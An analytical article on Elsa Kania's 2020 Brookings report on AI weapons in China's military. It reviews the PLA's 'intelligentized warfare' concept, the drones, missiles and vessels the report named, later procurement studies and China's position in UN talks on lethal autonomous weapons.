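# Elsa Kania's 2020 Brookings report on AI weapons in China's military innovation

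## What did the report argue, and what does the PLA mean by "intelligentized warfare"?

*"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation*, a short report by Elsa B. Kania, covers work on artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy in weapons by the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, and the companies and laboratories that supply it. The Brookings Institution, a policy research organization in Washington, published it in April 2020. Using public sources, Kania found a great deal of research and experimentation, but no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met the PLA's own definition of an "AI weapon."

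At the time, Kania was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank, and a doctoral student in government at Harvard. She had also been a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which partnered with Brookings on the publication. Brookings' *Global China* overview introduces the set of papers on Chinese technology that includes hers; others cover 5G networks, semiconductors, biotechnology and space. The PDF's title has "Chinese military innovation," while the web page is titled *"AI weapons" in China's military innovation*, but both have the same executive summary.

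### The thesis and how sure Kania was of it

Kania wrote that it was "clear" that the Chinese military and defense industry had begun active research, development and experimentation on AI weapons. But public information did not allow a high-confidence judgment on how mature the systems were, or on whether, when and how widely the PLA had fielded weapons with greater autonomy. She added that future progress would depend on the PLA overcoming problems in testing, training and its "concepts of operations," the military term for plans for how a force will use its equipment in battle.

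The editors' summary in the Brookings overview is worded more firmly than the paper. It changes "active initiatives" to "major initiatives" and omits the sentence about confidence, though it still mentions the hurdles in testing and training.

The report's scope is also wider than its title suggests. Kania's working definition, given in an endnote, includes automation and adaptive control that support any part of the targeting process, as well as machine learning that makes guidance more precise. Adaptive control is software that adjusts itself as conditions change, for instance while a missile is in flight. A missile that a person aims and launches could therefore fall within her subject, and her finding of widespread activity applies to this broad field, not specifically to weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

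### What the sources can show

Kania drew on Chinese military and state newspapers, above all the *PLA Daily*, and on engineering journals, official speeches, interviews with weapons designers and arms companies' publicity. A newspaper essay is evidence of what the leadership wants officers to think about. A technical paper, such as the 2019 article she cites on using a neural network to detect targets at sea by radar, shows that researchers are working on a problem, but not that they have produced a weapon. Company publicity shows what a firm hopes to sell.

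Kania cautions that a weapon's appearance alone does not show how autonomous it is, since a remotely controlled drone and one that flies itself can look identical. Public claims may also be deceptive. She quotes a senior missile designer who promised cruise missiles with "a very high level of AI and autonomy," but points out in a note that the remark appeared in English, in *China Daily*, and so was probably aimed at a Western audience. She also thought it very likely that, because of secrecy, PLA capabilities extended well beyond anything visible in public. Her estimate could therefore be too high for some systems and too low for others.

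Analysts at CSET have criticized English-language studies in this field for relying on leaders' statements and official plans, which are poor indicators of what happens in practice and which a skeptic can dismiss as "cheap talk." They suggest also reading what officers and the defense industry write. Kania had used many of these writings, but without a defined sample, so readers cannot tell how typical any one article is. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* was later more systematic, using 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 to identify the problems Chinese defense experts saw.

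### From mechanized to intelligentized warfare

PLA theorists divide modern war into stages by their dominant technology. Mechanized warfare depends on engines and armor. "Informatized" warfare (信息化), the present stage, depends on sensors, data links and precision guidance. In "intelligentized" warfare (智能化), the stage they expect next, AI will matter as much as information technology does now. Kania (2017) laid out this scheme for English-speaking readers in *Battlefield Singularity*, her earlier and much longer study for CNAS.

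Informatization, the second stage, put sensors and communications on ships, aircraft and vehicles and began to join them into networks. These networks produced more data than commanders and their staffs could use. In the third stage, PLA writers expect AI to process that data at machine speed, so that a commander can understand the situation and decide sooner than the enemy. Some PLA thinkers foresee the tempo of combat rising until human thought can no longer keep up, a point they call a "singularity" on the battlefield.

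Command is thus at least as central to the idea as weapons are. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, did much to make command central when it beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016. The PLA held high-level seminars on the result, and according to Kania, influential strategists took it as proof that a machine could manage the kind of complex analysis that war requires.

The stages are not clearly separated. Major General Wang Kebin, who had directed informatization on the PLA's former General Staff, described intelligentization as the last of three steps *within* the information revolution, after digitalization and networking. Other writers treat it as a new era. Kania reports both views and adds that the same Chinese word is also an ordinary adjective for any device with AI in it. The PLA can also start one stage before finishing another. A 2019 *PLA Daily* article cited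 in the Brookings report discusses how to combine all three stages in the same equipment, a practical problem for an army that had struggled with the first two.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in a study for the American research organization CNA, also drew on articles by Chinese writers and reached an interpretation similar to Kania's. They prefer the plainer translation "intelligent warfare" and describe the concept as one of a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy.

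### Fear of a gap, hope of overtaking

Kania describes the PLA's motives as part anxiety and part ambition. The anxiety concerns the United States, which PLA writers call the "powerful adversary" (强敌) and use as their benchmark. China had come late to the information revolution in warfare, and its officers did not want to be late again. In its July 2019 defense white paper, the Chinese government named "technology surprise and a growing technological generation gap" among the risks to the country's military security and described intelligentized warfare as "on the horizon."

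American policy added to this worry. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to use superior technology to cancel an opponent's advantages and concentrated on AI, robotics, autonomous guidance, advanced computing and big data. Kania showed in 2017 that PLA researchers followed it closely, and in the Brookings report she suggested that such announcements "may have triggered a redoubling of Chinese efforts." Her caution is warranted because, by her own account, the PLA's interest in AI goes back to projects on robotics and expert systems in the mid-1980s, and the shock of AlphaGo came in the same few years as the Third Offset. Her evidence shows that Chinese strategists studied the American program, but it cannot show what they would have done without it.

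The stock phrase for this ambition is *wandao chaoche* (弯道超车), "overtaking on the bend." A trailing car has a better chance of passing on a bend than on a straight road, and the idea is that a change of technology similarly makes an established military lead worth less. Xi Jinping used the image in remarks that Kania translates as "turning sharply to surpass." She also quotes a blunter version, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!", from Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA.

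Official policy had begun to reflect these ideas in 2017. That July, China's government issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, a largely civilian program that aimed for world leadership by 2030. It called for military uses of AI in command decision-making, "military deduction" (wargames and simulation) and defense equipment. In the fall, Xi told the 19th Party Congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization," and linked this to joint operations that run on networked information systems. Kania reads his words as authoritative guidance to the armed forces, but notes that the Central Military Commission had not published a strategy explaining what they meant in practice. Outside analysts in 2020 therefore had to guess at the military's priorities, though the general direction was fairly clear.

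### "AI weapon," "intelligentized" and "autonomous"

The PLA's official dictionary of military terms defined "AI weapon" (人工智能武器) as early as 2011. Kania translates the definition as "a weapon that utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically." The entry lists its usual parts as systems for collecting and managing information, a knowledge base, decision aids, and systems that carry out the mission. "Knowledge base" is a term from expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by human specialists. The wording predates the boom in neural networks, which are what most people now mean by AI.

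To meet the PLA's definition, a weapon must use AI and automatically carry out the whole sequence from pursuit to destruction. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 instead defines an autonomous weapon by the human operator's role. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, regardless of the kind of software it uses to select them.

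Kania found that Chinese strategists and scientists write about "AI weapons" or "intelligentized weapons" (智能化武器) more often than about "autonomous weapons" (自主武器). An intelligentized weapon need not be autonomous. For example, a remotely piloted drone might carry a neural network that detects vehicles in the video and marks them on the pilot's screen. If the pilot alone decides whether to fire, the drone uses AI but isn't autonomous in the American sense. A ship's defensive gun, by contrast, can select and engage targets without AI. In automatic mode, it follows fixed rules and shoots at any object approaching above a set speed on a set course.

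Kania calls the Chinese preference in vocabulary "subtle but potentially significant." She thinks it may reflect a greater interest in how intelligently a weapon finds and strikes its target. Word choice is weak evidence for this. Kania notes that "autonomous weapons" is common in Chinese writing about the United Nations talks on these weapons, so writers may be matching their terms to their audience. She also warns that officers and scientists do not always distinguish AI from autonomy.

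The distinction helps in interpreting her main finding. The PLA could have many intelligentized weapons in service and still have no AI weapon as the 2011 dictionary defines one. An exhibition label that says "intelligent" is at most evidence of an intelligentized weapon.

### How Kania's account changed

The Brookings report was part of several years of work, during which Kania changed her view on one important point. In the executive summary of *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), she wrote that the PLA might be more willing than the US military to take people "out of the loop" and let a weapon or command system act without human involvement in the decision. By 2020 she saw "no clear evidence" that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove humans from decision-making. She expected the PLA, in the near term, to keep a person either approving each attack or supervising with the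 power to stop it, because the technology was not good enough to do otherwise.

Kania's view of the concept grew broader and looser over time. In 2017, drawing partly on conversations with PLA academics, she reported that the PLA did not yet seem to have a coherent, agreed theory of AI in warfare. In June 2019 she testified on Chinese military AI before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The Brookings report cites that testimony for the point that "military intelligentization" extends beyond AI and autonomy to weapons that only use adaptive control.

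In a 2021 academic article on the PLA's strategic thinking, Kania wrote that intelligentization was hard to define precisely. She acknowledged that PLA authors used the word in varying and sometimes inconsistent ways, and that her own understanding had shifted since she first discussed it publicly in February 2017. She also acknowledged that some Chinese military writers were skeptical of the idea. Her larger argument was still that the PLA wanted to overtake the United States, and that its culture, organization and operational needs would probably lead it to use the technology differently.

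"Intelligentized warfare" adequately names the direction in which the PLA wants to go, but it is a poor checklist because two officers who both endorse it may have different things in mind.

### The concept in 2026

Xi returned to the theme on July 30, 2026, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body. He called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further development of the network information system to "gradually establish an intelligent military system," according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Official English translations tend to use "intelligent" where Kania writes "intelligentized," so this is probably the same idea. Xi also paired AI with networks in 2017. The word "gradually" suggests that he thinks the system still has to be built.

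PLA writers have since described how command should work. Zhang and Meng's (2026) *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in ways of thinking in intelligentized war"), published in the *PLA Daily* on November 24, 2026, proposes that people make the qualitative judgments and machines do the quantitative work. Algorithms would filter an excess of data and estimate the probability of each enemy course of action. The commander would then choose a plan that is good enough in the time available rather than search for the best one. Soldiers, drones and command posts would all act as "nodes" that observe and assess for themselves, so that the force could keep functioning after losing a headquarters. That last idea is hard to reconcile with the Party's habit of centralized control, which Kania had expected to make Chinese leaders reluctant to hand decisions to subordinates, let alone machines.

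Other articles acknowledge that much remains to be done. The *PLA Daily*'s *军规先于算法* (2026) ("Military rules before algorithms"), from October, says intelligentized war is only beginning to emerge. It argues that technical superiority does not turn into fighting ability on its own, and that muskets and tanks changed war through new organization, tactics and command. Zhang (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先* ("Striving to be first on the intelligentized track"), complains that some units have received new equipment but still plan by old habits, using intelligentized platforms with the mindset of mechanized war. Without shared data and trained people, he writes, an advanced device is just a high-tech ornament. The image of overtaking on a bend also returns, now as a warning that whoever is half a beat slow will hardly get another chance.

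Zhang's article is an exhortation, and he doesn't indicate how many units he has in mind. But he finds weaknesses in training and ways of operating, and Kania had said six years earlier that China's progress would depend on much the same things.

In late November 2026, Kang and Jia (2026) reported in *新版《军语》新词新义折射备战打仗鲜明导向* ("New terms in the new military dictionary reflect a clear focus on preparing for war") that a new edition of the PLA's dictionary was going out to the whole force, with more than 80 percent of the 2011 edition's content updated. New entries include "unmanned swarm saturation attack" and "bionic robot technology." But an expert at the Academy of Military Science who helped compile it told them that it meets the needs of joint operations under future *informatized* conditions, a term from the stage before intelligentized warfare. Kang and Jia do not say whether the new edition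 keeps the entry for "AI weapon."

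## Which weapons did the report identify, and what has become of them?

Kania names about a dozen weapons and research programs. For each, it helps to ask whether its makers had shown it in public, whether the PLA had bought it, whether units were using it, and whether anyone had proved that it could find and attack targets by itself. These are separate questions because an exhibited prototype may not be in service, and a weapon in service may depend on a human pilot. In 2020, public evidence did not establish that anything on her list could find and attack targets by itself.

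| System | Position in spring 2020 | Basis for claims of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| GJ-1 and GJ-2 armed drones | In air force service | The designer's description |
| WS-43 and CH-901 loitering munitions | Deployed, according to Kania | A remark by Kania, without details |
| Converted tanks and J-6 fighters | Reports of conversions | Press reports, mostly of remote control |
| "Intelligent" missiles | Research | Technical papers and a designer's forecast |
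| JARI and Sea Iguana vessels | On display | Trade press and makers' publicity |
| HN-1 undersea glider | In use in a 2018 exercise | Not a weapon |
| 912 Project submarines | Reported research | One newspaper story |
| Blowfish A3 drone | On sale abroad | The maker's marketing |

### Drones, tanks and old fighters

The evidence that a weapon is in service is strongest for the GJ-1 and its successor, the GJ-2, which the air force uses for reconnaissance and precision strikes. Their designer called the GJ-1 "highly intelligent" and said it could land by itself when it met unexpected conditions. Designers have reason to praise their products, and this remark describes automatic landing, which airliners can also do, rather than an ability to choose targets.

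At Brookings's launch event in May 2020, Kania also named two loitering munitions that do not appear in her paper, the WS-43 and CH-901. A loitering munition circles an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the strike. She described both as deployed and as having "some level of autonomy," but did not say which functions they performed on their own. Many loitering munitions send video to an operator, who picks the target.

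The PLA had also reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or with some autonomy. According to one of Kania's sources, a 2019 item on the Chinese news site Sina, the army had fielded unmanned combat vehicles that a crew could control remotely from a Type 99A tank. If that is right, people were still driving these vehicles.

Reports of unmanned J-6s, a fighter design from the early Cold War, go back to 2013 and place some at an air base in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan. Kania suggests that the PLA might use such aircraft to overwhelm Taiwan's air defenses in an invasion. Expendable jets could do this without AI by flying preset courses.

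### Missiles that recognize targets

Automatic target recognition is software that picks out a target in the data from a weapon's sensors. A missile's seeker, the sensor in its nose, scans the scene ahead with radar, infrared or a camera. The software separates possible targets from clutter such as waves or buildings. It then measures features of each object, such as its length or the shape of its radar echo, and compares them with stored examples. In newer systems, a neural network trained on many labeled images or echoes classifies the objects. If the match is good enough, the missile steers toward that object, and the software keeps checking the match as the missile closes in.

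How much this software decides depends on the commander's orders. If a commander fires an anti-ship missile at a known group of warships with orders to hit the largest, the software only has to work out which radar echo comes from that ship. It has far more to decide if the commander sends the missile to search a wide stretch of sea.

Kania points out that China's work on target recognition predates the debate about autonomous weapons. From 2015 an institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation (CASIC), a state-owned missile maker, worked on recognizing targets with deep learning and on combining data from several radars. It also tried to compress neural networks, which is useful because a missile has little room for computers. In 2016 its team ran a competition in classifying radar targets that attracted companies and universities with AI expertise. Kania's sources are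 CASIC and an interview with the laboratory's director. They are good evidence that the research took place, but not of how well it worked.

The boldest claim about missiles comes from the CASIC designer whose forecast appeared in the English-language *China Daily* in 2016. He expected commanders to be able to fire and forget future cruise missiles, or stay involved after launch by controlling them in real time or giving them more tasks in flight.

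Chinese researchers also wrote about using neural networks to guide hypersonic glide vehicles, which maneuver at more than five times the speed of sound. The network would adapt the vehicle's control to changing conditions rather than recognize targets.

### Boats, gliders and the 912 Project

In September 2018, a subsidiary of the China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation unveiled JARI, an unmanned surface vessel reportedly intended for both the PLA Navy and export, at a defense exhibition. The corporation also displayed the Sea Iguana, an amphibious craft that might support a landing. A larger vessel, the JARI-USV-A, appeared at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024. Work on the design had therefore continued, but the display does not show that the navy had put either JARI vessel into service.

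Undersea gliders were already in use in 2020. A glider sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn that motion into slow forward travel. It can collect ocean data for long periods, which helps a navy hunt submarines, but it does not carry out attacks. The PLA Navy used one, the HN-1, in exercises in the South China Sea in 2018.

The 912 Project, a classified program to build AI-enabled submarines, is the most dramatic item on the list and among the least certain. Kania's only source for it is a July 2018 story in the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. The story could be based on a real leak, an exaggeration or a deliberate signal. Kania writes "reportedly" and treats fully autonomous submarines as a long-term goal. She thought AI would help human crews sooner, for example by processing sonar signals.

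### Why no system qualified as an "AI weapon"

Kania's central finding was that she had no direct evidence of the PLA formally fielding a weapon fully consistent with its 2011 definition, under which the weapon itself pursues, distinguishes and destroys its target. Given the words "direct," "formally" and "fully," the finding does not rule out secret weapons, trials in a few units, or weapons that do most of what the definition requires. She also wrote that a number of systems were "analogous or comparable in their functionality."

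Photographs could not have shown whether a weapon was autonomous, because autonomy depends on software, data links and orders. Contract records are also unclear. In *Harnessed Lightning*, a CSET study of Chinese military purchasing, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) had difficulty distinguishing contracts for remotely piloted aircraft from those for truly autonomous ones, because Chinese engineers often use the terms interchangeably and the notices contain few technical details.

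The ASN-301, one of the systems in that study, is a Chinese copy of Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that homes in on radar transmissions without an operator choosing the particular radar. It comes close to the American definition of an autonomous weapon, but whether it is an AI weapon in the PLA's sense depends on whether a simple radar-homing device counts as AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues include it among systems that Chinese suppliers advertise, which does not establish how many the PLA has.

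### Exports and the 90 percent claim

In November 2019 the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones to Middle Eastern buyers and promoting them as fully autonomous, even in carrying out targeted strikes. Esper did not name a product. Kania thought he might have meant one from Ziyan, a private Chinese company that showed its Blowfish A3, a small unmanned helicopter, at a Russian air show that year. She could not confirm the helicopter's abilities beyond the company's marketing. Esper's warning is therefore weak evidence that the drones could do what their sellers promised.

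The wider export trade is easier to document. State-owned firms marketed the Wing Loong and CH-4 armed drones abroad, and the CH-4's maker had opened factories in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. Chinese drones were cheaper than American ones, and Chinese firms would sell to armed forces that American firms could not or would not supply. Some of the drones crashed. Kania thought the sales could also help China improve the aircraft by providing data from foreign customers' experience.

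Her claim that Chinese companies had made "over 90%" of armed drone sales "to date" is much weaker. The endnote cites works from 2015 and 2016, which cannot cover the four years before her report. She also does not say whether the figure counts aircraft, contracts or money. Elsewhere she cites the arms-transfer database of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) for the more modest claim that China led in exports of medium-altitude, long-endurance drones. Many drones in that class are unarmed, and a country can lead a market with far less than 90 percent of sales. Turkey has since become a major exporter of armed drones, so the figure is no guide to the market in 2026.

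### What the PLA has bought since

Fedasiuk and colleagues collected procurement data from almost the same date that can be used to check Kania's list. The data cover 66,207 procurement notices that PLA units and state defense firms published from the end of March to the beginning of December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public awards of equipment contracts. The researchers searched the awards for 14 terms, such as "intelligent," "unmanned" and "algorithm," and found 523 of interest, then removed 180 that were unrelated to AI or autonomy. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

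From this, CSET estimates that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. That is about 1.9 percent of China's roughly $86 billion military equipment budget, so CSET seems to have treated a share of contracts as a share of spending. It intends the figure as a minimum, since research spending and secret programs would add to it.

More than a third of the contracts, 121 of the 343, were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft. This supports Kania's view that the PLA was building on its strength in drones. But where the notices listed a price, the average was only about $240,000 and the highest was $3 million. Such sums can pay for software, components and small vehicles, but not a fleet of combat aircraft. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the large programs are probably secret or otherwise missing from their data. The army spent $900,000 on "drone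 swarm targets" in October 2020, but the contract does not specify how it would use them.

Five of the contracts were for autonomous underwater vehicles. The Strategic Support Force, then the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, ordered some that summer from Tianhe Defense. These orders are firmer evidence of interest in undersea autonomy than the newspaper story about the 912 Project, but they don't connect Tianhe's vehicles with that program.

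CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identifies 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, or about 119 a month, compared with 43 a month in the 2020 data. Comparing the two figures does not give a reliable growth rate, because the newer study also used a language model to find contracts and counted hardware and data services that might support AI. State-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the PLA still led the field.

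Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined an earlier stage of procurement, when the PLA invites companies to make offers. Their collection has more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They translated the documents with a language model, then read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes.

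Target recognition remained a priority in the requests. The PLA wanted software to remove clutter from sensor data and to help missiles tell targets from their surroundings. It also wanted AI to identify submarines by sound and to improve how torpedoes home in on targets. This fits Kania's expectation that AI would assist with sonar before it commanded submarines. The PLA also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles.

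Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems, but this is weak evidence that the PLA was not buying any, because their collection includes no classified documents and for this first study they largely set aside robotics and autonomous vehicles, the categories closest to Kania's subject. A request also does not prove that a company delivered a working product or that a unit adopted it.

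### The 2025 parade

China's military parade in September 2025 featured unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In 2020, Kania wrote that the air force was still "exploring options" for teaming piloted and unmanned aircraft. The hardware displayed in 2025 came from several lines of work that she had identified.

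The Decoder calls the combat aircraft autonomous, but a parade cannot demonstrate that. An aircraft might fly itself in formation with a piloted jet but still need a person to approve every shot. A parade is also a display for foreign governments, so Kania's caution about Chinese publicity applies here too.

The investment behind the display had begun years earlier. The Institute for the Study of War's *Lessons Learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) reports that the PLA had invested heavily in AI-enabled unmanned systems and swarming technology before the war in Ukraine. That supports Kania's 2020 judgment that the activity was real, though much of her evidence for individual weapons was thin.

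### Data, chips and staff

Chinese specialists have described many of the obstacles themselves. For CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick read 130 journal articles and selected 59 because they discussed barriers to military AI. People at PLA institutions wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry researchers 16 and civilian academics 12, while most of the others gave no affiliation. The writers worried about sensor quality, weak standards and testing, and how to collect and manage military data. They also doubted that communications would survive a major war or that commanders could trust AI systems enough to rely on them.

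Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career in China, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. If an author urges the PLA to develop better sensors, Bresnick infers that its present ones fall short. This inference is reasonable but may overstate the problems, since engineers everywhere ask for better equipment. The authors may also have known little about secret programs.

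Data is a particular problem for target recognition. A seeker that identifies ships or aircraft by their radar echoes needs examples of those echoes, and Fedasiuk and colleagues report that the PLA has struggled to get them, partly because it has so little operational experience. At the Brookings event, Kania also called training data and testing major challenges. She added that the US military faced some of the same problems, and that the two countries were starting from more similar positions in AI than in other areas of military competition.

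Kania noted in 2020 that advanced chips were a weakness, and the PLA was still seeking them abroad several years later. Probasco and colleagues found requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and for Chinese language models trained on American hardware. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick used the procurement documents to argue for tighter limits in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. China is also developing substitutes. Reuters reviewed procurement notices and patents and found that PLA-affiliated organizations were seeking and using chips from the Chinese company Huawei, though it could not verify every tender behind a related study. The documents do not show how far Huawei's chips have replaced American ones.

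There is less evidence about staff. Kania cited shortages of technical workers and engineering experience across the defense industry. She also noted an "intelligent weapons experimental class" at the Beijing Institute of Technology, which was meant to train more specialists and had a first intake of 31 students. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick still considered it unclear whether the PLA had the skilled people it needed. Some of the 130 articles he had read for CSET raised the same concern, but he left staffing out of that analysis.

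## Does China want to ban autonomous weapons?

While Chinese companies were building the drones and boats on Kania's list, Chinese diplomats were calling for a treaty against one kind of autonomous weapon. They did so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that lets states add protocols on particular weapons. The CCW's members began discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2014 and have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts since 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

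### A ban on use only

On April 13, 2018, China's delegation told the expert group that it wanted to negotiate a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems." In *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article written that week for the legal website Lawfare, Kania (2018) drew attention to the word "use." According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, the delegation had stressed that the ban would cover only use.

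Under such a protocol, China or any other member could keep developing and stockpiling the weapons, and perhaps exporting them. An army that already owned them could break the ban quickly in a war, possibly by changing a software setting. Kania notes that on the day of the announcement, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

A ban on use alone is still a recognized form of arms control. In a December 2016 paper, China supported a binding protocol on LAWS similar to the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. That 1995 protocol bans states from using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not from developing them.

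China's position shifted more than once in these years. In its paper for the April 2018 meeting, released a few days before the announcement, China did not repeat its 2016 call for a protocol and recommended only considering how general legal norms apply. Its delegation then asked for a protocol. In October 2019, China told a UN General Assembly debate that states needed a legally binding instrument "to prevent automated killing by machines." Kania wrote that the delegation to the expert group had not clarified its position further by April 2020.

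### The five characteristics

The 2018 position paper is the best guide to which weapons China meant. It lists five basic characteristics of LAWS:

- **Lethality:** the weapon can kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes in the weapon's task or controls it at any stage, from start to finish.
- **Impossibility of termination:** "once started there is no way to terminate the device."
- **Indiscriminate effect:** the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets."
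- **Evolution:** the device learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations."

Kania does not object to the lethality test. In the 2018 article, she objects to the autonomy test because a weapon with even limited human involvement would not meet it. On termination, she says no military appears to want a weapon its operators cannot stop. A weapon with indiscriminate effect would already violate the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, so a ban on it would add little. Evolution seems to mean that the weapon keeps learning in battle, and an enemy could exploit that by feeding it misleading experiences.

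Kania's strongest objections are to termination and indiscriminate effect. Her objection to evolution is weaker because she also reports that future Chinese missiles might gain a "continual learning capability," so some designers may want this feature despite the danger.

Kania also points out that the list is much stricter than the PLA's own definition of an "AI weapon." The two hardly overlap, because the PLA's 2011 dictionary requires an AI weapon to *distinguish* its targets, while the diplomats' list requires indiscriminate effect, meaning that the weapon kills regardless of target. China could in principle have banned the use of every weapon that fits the diplomats' list without giving up any that fits the PLA's definition.

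### One munition under two definitions

Suppose an operator launches a loitering munition to search ten square kilometers for mobile missile launchers. The munition compares images from its camera with stored images. When it finds a match, it attacks without waiting for human approval. The operator watches on a screen and can call off the attack over a radio link until the last few seconds. The software does not change after launch.

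| Test | With the abort link | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | Not met | Arguably met |
| Impossibility of termination | Not met | Met |
| Indiscriminate effect | Not met | Not met |
| Evolution | Not met | Not met |
| US definition of an autonomous weapon | Met | Met |

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as LAWS, this munition is far outside China's definition, even without the abort link. If any one characteristic were enough, the munition would count because it is lethal, but so would a rifle, which cannot be what China meant. The paper also presents the characteristics as basic features that LAWS should include, which fits the reading that all five are required. If lethality and autonomy together were enough, whether the munition counted would depend on the abort link. The paper does not settle whether, on that reading, a munition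 built with an abort link would count if an enemy jammed the link and the operator could no longer stop it.

None of this affects the American definition, which depends only on whether an activated weapon can select and engage targets by itself. Kania quotes the older version of Directive 3000.09, which uses "human operator" where the January 2023 version uses "operator." Both versions explicitly include weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so the munition counts as autonomous with or without its link.

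But China's definition was meant for a ban, while the American one mainly determines which weapons need extra review. The directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and senior officials must approve many autonomous designs. A government can more easily accept a broad definition when it leads to a review rather than a ban. Even so, Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to the directive in 2020, so the PLA had no published rules for weapons that China's definition left out.

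The American text may soon change. President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering an update within 90 days, according to Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons"), a Xinhua report based on *The Washington Post*. The US government had not published a new version by late September.

### Legal warfare or an unsettled position?

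In Kania's view, China was courting the movement for a ban while continuing to pursue a broad range of autonomous weapons. She connects this with "legal warfare" (法律战), a PLA concept of using law to constrain and delegitimize an opponent while avoiding being constrained by it. In 2018 she suggested that Beijing might hope to pressure the United States and other democracies, where public opinion on such weapons carries more weight.

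Kania's suspicion had some precedent. China had denounced American "hegemonism" in cyberspace while building its own offensive cyber forces, and in 2017 it reportedly rejected the final report of a UN expert group on information security. But Kania also cites the political scientist Iain Johnston's finding that China since Mao has sometimes accepted arms control agreements that constrained it. Legal warfare is a military doctrine, and its existence does not show that Chinese diplomats had it in mind when they wrote the five characteristics.

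In an endnote to the Brookings report, Kania also raises the possibility that the foreign ministry may have lacked clarity, or that China may not have had a consensus position. The changes of April 2018 fit this well, since a government carrying out a careful plan would have had little reason to leave the protocol out of its paper and then ask for one days later. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023), Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Ingvild Bode find competing practices among Chinese actors. If they are right, China's position is partly the product of groups that handle human control differently, and outsiders may mistake the resulting ambiguity for strategy.

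Chinese officials give different reasons for caution. The 2018 paper warns against prejudging the outcome of the talks in ways that "may impede the development of AI technology," which has many civilian uses. It also raises concern about whether LAWS can tell soldiers from civilians, and recommends human-machine interaction to prevent indiscriminate killing. Officials also tie arms control to access to technology. Since 2021 China has sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the peaceful uses of technology, which opposes undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. In October 2026 its representative again paired the two subjects at the UN, according to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026). This argument serves China's interests, since American export controls limit its supply of advanced chips, but many developing countries share the complaint.

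The PLA had begun to pay some attention to legal questions. Its Academy of Military Science held a conference on the law of military AI in September 2019, and some officers with legal training wanted lawyers closer to the chain of command. Kania found these concerns less prominent than in the United States, whose military has a large corps of lawyers.

Other major powers also protected their own programs. By April 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel, France and Britain had explicitly rejected a ban, while 26 countries supported one. Britain also had a demanding definition, under which an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent." That month, a House of Lords committee criticized the definition as out of step with other governments. Unlike the other major powers, China publicly supported a ban, which is why its narrow definition led to accusations of inconsistency.

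### "Unacceptable" and "acceptable" weapons

In December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI as a whole to the CCW's review conference, which members hold about every five years. China asked governments, especially major powers, to develop military AI with restraint, not to use it to seek absolute military advantage, and to keep weapons under human control. The paper offered principles for governments to follow but did not list weapons to ban.

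In a July 2022 working paper, China divided autonomous weapons into two groups. It said states should prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined by the same five characteristics as in 2018, in nearly the same words. "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous, but they had to stay under human control, comply with the law of armed conflict, and allow people to suspend them at any time. France, Germany and several other European states also proposed a two-part approach that year, so China's proposal was part of a wider trend.

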